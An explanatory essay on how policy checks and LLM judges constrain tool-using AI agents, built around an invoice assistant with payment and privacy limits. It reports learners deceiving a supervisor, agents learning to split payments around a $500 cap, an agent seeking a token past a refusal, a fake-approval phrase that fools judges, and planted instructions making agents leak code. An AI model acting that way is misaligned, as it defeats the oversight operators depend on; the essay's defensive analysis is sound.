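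In the supervision test, each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the learners that got caught arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. But the whisky test shows that a learner that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage it does to itself.

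These results apply only in part to language models. In the setting they describe, the choice of algorithm matters because the learner records the executed action rather than the one it proposed. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the learner records its proposal instead, an intervention that depends only on the proposal becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning will learn to take account of it. A harness keeps the proposed call in the context, followed by the refusal. A language model trained on such sessions could therefore learn to avoid refusals, and changing the algorithm is unlikely to make it ignore them.

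The guarantee for Q-learning also requires the learner to execute every action in every state repeatedly during training. A check that blocks every payment above $500 breaks this condition. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which later described the same process with causal diagrams, notes that an agent that ignores what it knows about the override will generally do worse than it could. An agent that is good at reaching its goals and knows about the override is therefore likely to use that knowledge.

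A language model can also adapt without further training, by reading a refusal, working out what caused it and proposing something else a few seconds later. The theory doesn't cover this because it describes where a learner ends up after very long training. PocketOS's agent, for example, went looking for a Railway token and found one without needing any training on them.

The broader point, that behaviour under a constraint depends on what training rewards, does seem to hold for language models. Search-R1 and the retrained Qwen3-4B are both consistent with it. If a developer trains an invoice assistant with L1 switched on, rewards it for every invoice settled, and counts two payments of $350 as settling a $700 invoice, training will reward the split. The assistant will probably learn to split payments whether or not anyone has told it about the $500 limit. The developer can avoid this by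 also enforcing L3 during training, and by rewarding the assistant as much for reporting a blocked invoice to the finance manager as for paying a permitted one.

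## Limits that no check can apply exactly

Training can make the assistant likely to report a blocked invoice to the finance manager, but the policy check can't guarantee that it will. The check works by refusing calls, and an assistant that doesn't write to the manager makes no call to refuse. The check could enforce L4 by refusing any email that contains personal data, but no program can always tell which emails do.

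### What refusing can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop the program it watches, it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation is visible in a finite history. L2 is a safety property because once the day's payments come to $1,110, the list of payments so far is enough to prove the breach, and nothing that happens later can undo it. To enforce L2, a check only needs to refuse any payment that would break the rule.

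The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because no finite history can prove a violation. If the bank hasn't confirmed a payment after a week, it may still do so tomorrow. A 24-hour deadline would make a violation detectable, but a check still couldn't prevent it, because it can't make the bank confirm in time. The company could instead forbid new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed. A check can enforce that rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time, but one slow confirmation then holds up every other invoice.

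Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, are monitors that can not only stop a program but also hold back an action and insert it later. An edit automaton could keep each payment in a buffer and release it only when the confirmation arrives. This works if the clerk gives the confirmation, but not if the bank does, because the bank can't confirm a payment it has never received.

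Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, builds on both results and asks what a check can enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action. Ray requires the check to prevent every violation and never to block or change anything while the agent is complying. No check can meet both conditions for the confirmation rule, because when the assistant proposes a payment, the history looks the same whether or not a confirmation will follow. If the check allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule has been broken. If it refuses, it may block a payment that the bank would have confirmed. Ray proves that neither substituting a different action nor deciding at random solves the problem.

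Ray then describes exactly which policies a check can enforce. The check in this model has a fixed set of internal states, a few registers that each store a value such as an account number, and counters, which can include one for each supplier. It can enforce a policy under both conditions if and only if the policy permits at least one course of action, the policy is a safety property, and the check can use its states, registers and counters to recognise every history that hasn't yet broken the policy. L1, L2 and L3 all meet these requirements.

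The theorem makes two large assumptions. The first is that any question about meaning gets the right answer, so L4 would be as enforceable as L1 if something could reliably recognise personal data. The second is that refusing a call has no effect outside the check, which leaves out how the agent responds to the refusal.

### Analysing a policy in advance

Before using a policy, a company might want a program to look for mistakes in it. One basic test is whether the policy can ever refuse a call, since a policy that never does is probably wrong. Ray proves that no program can perform this test on every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that refuses a call if and only if a given program finishes. No general method can determine whether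 a program will finish. The check could still enforce this policy one call at a time.

The analysis becomes possible again if counters only go up, the policy compares each one only with fixed numbers, and one supplier's counter never affects another's. Suppose the policy caps payments to each supplier at $1,000. Every total above $1,000 breaks the cap in the same way, so if payments are in whole dollars, the analyser has to consider only 1,002 values, from 0 to "1,001 or more". It also has to examine only one supplier, because if payments to any supplier can exceed the cap, they can do so without payments to the others. A daily cap needs no reset, because each day can have its own counter. The analysis needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it can take a very long time for a complicated policy.

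L2's ledger doesn't meet these conditions because its held total falls when the bank rejects a payment. But the total always stays between 0 and 1,000, so a program could still check every case. The impossibility result applies to a general tool for arbitrary policies, which a company with four limits rarely needs.

### The arithmetic of a fallible judge

To enforce L4, the check needs a judge, usually a language model, that reads each outgoing email and decides whether it contains a customer's personal data. The judge can allow an email that breaks L4 (a miss) or block one that complies (a false block).

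Suppose the company's agents write 10,000 emails to outsiders in a year and 50 of them break L4. The judge misses 2% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless emails:

| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 emails that break L4 | 49 | 1 |
| 9,950 emails that comply | about 498 | about 9,452 |

One violation gets through, which may be acceptable. But the judge blocks about 547 emails, and only 49 of them, or 9%, are violations. If a person reviews the blocked emails, most will be harmless, and the reviewer may soon approve them all without reading them, including the violations. For half of the blocks to be right, the judge would have to block only about 0.5% of harmless emails instead of 5%.

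Making the judge more lenient reduces false blocks but increases misses. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics. Under this lemma, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks for any given information, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Suppose the company adds a second judge with the same error rates and blocks an email if either judge objects. If the two always make the same mistakes, nothing changes. If they never make a mistake on the same email, the single miss disappears, but false blocks double to 995.

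Better information can improve both rates at once. A judge that can look up Mrs Okafor in the customer database has a much easier task than one that sees only her name in an email about a parcel.

### How well judges did in tests

Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, for how likely each instruction was to break a policy. Given a random user task and a random attacker's goal, the best model would rate the attacker's goal as riskier about 86% of the time and the worst about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not always better at this.

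A company that needs a guarantee can set the judge's threshold by conformal calibration. This method takes the judge's scores on n known violations, puts them in ascending order and uses the score at position

⌊(n + 1) × t⌋,

where t is the highest acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. The check blocks anything that scores at least that high. If the position is zero, it blocks everything. For a miss rate of 5%, the method needs at least 19 violations, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 attackers' goals at a time, which was too few, so at 5% every judge blocked everything. At 10%, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but also blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

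A guarantee for a whole run needs far more examples than a guarantee for a single call. To keep the chance of any miss in ten calls below 5%, the simplest version of the method allows a 0.5% chance of a miss on each call, which requires at least 199 known violations. Few companies will have 199 recorded leaks of personal data.

These judges saw only an instruction, without the conversation or any tool results, so they may do better in actual use. Ray tested the value of context with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair and their accompanying text were identical, except that the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the call from the tool's output as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs, and one with half a billion did so in none. CaMeL would handle all 123 pairs correctly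 if its origin labels were right.

Attackers can also address the judge. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval, 8 of 11 judges missed 20 to 60 percentage points more violations at a fixed threshold. Calibration doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the violations in use resemble the examples. Let δ be the guaranteed risk for a run of H calls, and suppose planted text can raise the miss rate of any call by up to η. The guarantee then weakens to

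δ + Hη.

If a guarantee permits a 5% risk over ten calls, an increase of half a percentage point per call is enough to double that risk, and an increase of 20 points per call leaves no guarantee.

### When a refusal changes what comes next

Most companies would test a judge on records of past runs, in which nothing blocked the agent. Ray shows why this can mislead. Suppose two versions of an assistant behave identically when nothing blocks them, with a fifth of their first calls being violations and all of their second calls harmless. If a check refuses the first call, version A's next call is still harmless, but version B's is a violation 30% of the time.

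Suppose also that the judge can't tell the calls apart and the company tolerates no violations. The check then has to refuse every first call, which blocks an average of 0.8 harmless calls per run. That is enough for version A, but for version B the check must also refuse every second call, which raises the average to 1.5. The records from unguarded runs are the same for both versions, so however many the company collects, it can't learn from them which average applies.

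If the company knows exactly how the agent responds to refusals, it can calculate the best possible check. Ray does this for a made-up agent that gets one retry, with the risk of a violation held to 5%. A check that remembers what it refused blocks an average of 0.55 harmless calls per run. One that uses only the judge's current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Remembering refusals helps here because a retry after a suspicious call is far more likely to be a violation than a retry after an innocent-looking one, even though the judge gives both retries the same score.

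Nobody knows the responses of a real agent in such detail, so the practical alternative is to run it with the check switched on. Ray did this on AgentDojo with a small local agent and two judges:

| Check | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

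The smaller judge stopped nearly everything, including nearly all the attacks. The larger one was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, and 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that refusals change what the agent does. Some of them could be due to chance, since an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Either way, counting only the 29 prevented attacks would badly overestimate how much the larger judge helps.

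### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies use a judge of this kind. They were available as a preview as of November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. An administrator writes rules in plain English. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway outside the agent sends the call, the conversation and the rules to another language model. According to Google Cloud, this judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message before the call reaches the agent.

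In Google's main example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company email addresses. In Help Net Security's account, the judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also stops the agent from deleting drafts after the agent reads hidden instructions to do so in a planning document. No rule mentions deletion, but the user hadn't asked for it.

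A rule such as L4 is easy to add because the judge evaluates each rule as written, without translating it into a policy language. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warned that verdicts may vary and recommended using the policies alongside other controls. The judge can also use only the information it is given, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, somebody has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

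In an example from Google Cloud's guidance, a rule forbids an agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. The judge has confirmed only that the conversation mentions an approval, not that the vice president gave one. If the company let the judge decide on invoices above $500 this way, a clerk could get them approved by claiming that the finance manager had approved them. Such a rule needs the approval to come through a channel that neither the clerk nor the agent controls.

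Many of Google's recommended rules don't need a judge. One limits account credits to $50, which is L1 with a different number. Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits because a language model handles "$50" better than "reasonable", but ordinary code handles exact limits better than a language model does. The judge is more useful for the finance team's rule, because code can compare the recipient's address with the company's domain but can't recognise the quarterly results once the agent has paraphrased them.

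According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge doesn't support streaming, in which a model sends its answer piece by piece. An agent that streams may get no verdict. An administrator can also switch off the comparison with the user's request, so that the judge applies only the written rules. The example configuration blocks calls when the judge is unavailable, which is the right choice for payments. Each verdict also costs money. A sample log shows 1,859 tokens for judging one refund, so judging 10,000 emails of similar length would take nearly 19 million.

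A company can first run the judge in a dry-run mode, which logs every verdict but blocks nothing. It can then have people label a sample of those calls to estimate the rates of misses and false blocks. But a dry run is an unguarded run, so it has the weakness that Ray identifies. The company won't learn how its agent responds to denials until it turns enforcement on, which it should do for a few low-risk tasks before extending it to the rest.

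### A judge that can only say no

A deceived judge can do more harm if it can override the exact rules. If the check allows a call only when both the exact rules and the judge allow it, the judge can only add restrictions. Suppose a planted line makes the judge approve every payment. L1, L2 and L3 still apply, so the assistant can pay only approved suppliers, up to $1,000 a day. If the judge could grant exceptions to the exact rules, the same line could let the assistant pay any amount to anyone.

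Google's product follows the safer arrangement. Google Cloud says that the policies don't override access permissions or rate limits, so the judge can block a call that those controls allow but can't allow one they block. Google's consumer assistant, Gemini, also combines models and fixed rules. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers look for planted instructions in emails and web pages, and because no classifier catches them all, separate rules restrict which web addresses Gemini can open. Sapien's questions to a language model are similarly limited to one argument of one call.

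For L4, the company could let the assistant write only to addresses on its supplier list and have the judge read the text. If the judge were deceived, the assistant could still send Mrs Okafor's address to Northgate, which would be a breach, but it couldn't send it to an attacker's account. An attacker could also get the judge to block everything, which would stop the company's email until somebody noticed but wouldn't leak anything.

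### Replacing a vague rule with a stricter one

Another option is to replace L4 with a rule that code can check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* demonstrates this with an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved.

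The researchers adapt a method from aviation safety. They list the people an agent can affect, what each of them values, and what the agent could do to harm it. For the calendar, this produces two requirements, which they then turn into specifications:

| Requirement | Specification that a program can check |
|---|---|
| Leave private information out of notification emails, unless the user authorises it | All details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
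| Promptly tell the other attendees about a change | Directly after each change, the agent sends one email to every attendee |

The privacy specification forbids more than the requirement does. The agent can't tell Bob that the user has a lunch appointment, even if the user wouldn't mind. Read strictly, the specification even stops the agent from sharing the new meeting time, because the agent chose it by looking at the user's other events. The user can confirm that a detail is fit to share, but each confirmation interrupts them again. A more conservative policy in the same paper forbids all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. The agent has to list events to find a clash, so it couldn't notify anyone about the clash and would break the other specification every time.

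Schneider's result applies to the notification specification. After the agent moves a meeting, a check can refuse every other call until the agent has sent the emails, but it can't make the agent send them. If the agent stops after moving the meeting, Bob won't know about the change. To guarantee that the emails go out, the harness would have to send them itself.

To test the specifications, the researchers modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. The search covers only short sequences and a simplified agent, and its result depends on the privacy labels being correct.

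The same paper sorts actions into those that a program always refuses, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need a person's confirmation. The company could treat L4 in a similar way. The assistant could send a supplier a template such as "Invoice [number] lists [amount], but our order says [amount]" without further checks, if the harness fills in the blanks from the invoice and the order. The assistant could not use this template to mention Mrs Okafor. Any email with free text would go to the judge.

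Suppose templates cover 9,000 of the year's 10,000 emails. All 50 violations must then be among the other 1,000. With the same error rates as before, the judge still catches 49 violations but blocks only about 48 harmless emails instead of 498, so about half of its blocks are now right.

The company could also forbid free text. It would then need no judge and have no misses, at least by email. But the assistant couldn't tell Northgate that a delivery of paper had arrived wet, or ask whether a discount from last year still applied. L4 allows both messages, since neither contains personal data. A person would have to write them, along with the rest of the 1,000 emails that don't fit a template.

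### Harm from permitted actions

Some harm comes from combinations of actions that are each permitted. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use* mentions an agent that was allowed to read private code on GitHub and to publish changes there. Planted instructions led it to read the private code and then make it public. A rule about the order of actions or the flow of data could have prevented this, but only if somebody had anticipated the combination.

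In other cases, no rule about the agent's own actions would help. Suppose Northgate, an approved supplier, sends a $420 invoice for paper that it never delivered. The assistant pays $420 to the account on the company's list. The payment satisfies L1, L2 and L3, and the assistant has done what the clerk asked. The check can't detect the fraud because nothing it reads shows whether the paper arrived.

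The company could require a matching delivery record from the warehouse before each payment. Code could then catch invoices for goods that never arrived, but not if a warehouse worker signs for a delivery without counting the boxes. The check also can't catch an overcharge on paper that did arrive, unless somebody has recorded the agreed price of $350 where the check can read it.

The assistant can also do harm by spending the day's $1,000 on invoices that could have waited while an urgent one goes unpaid. A rule to pay the most urgent invoice first would fix this when the due dates are clear. But the clerk should decide whether to pay a small supplier early because it is short of cash, or whether to hold back a payment during a dispute over a faulty delivery. L1 to L3 permit either choice in each case.
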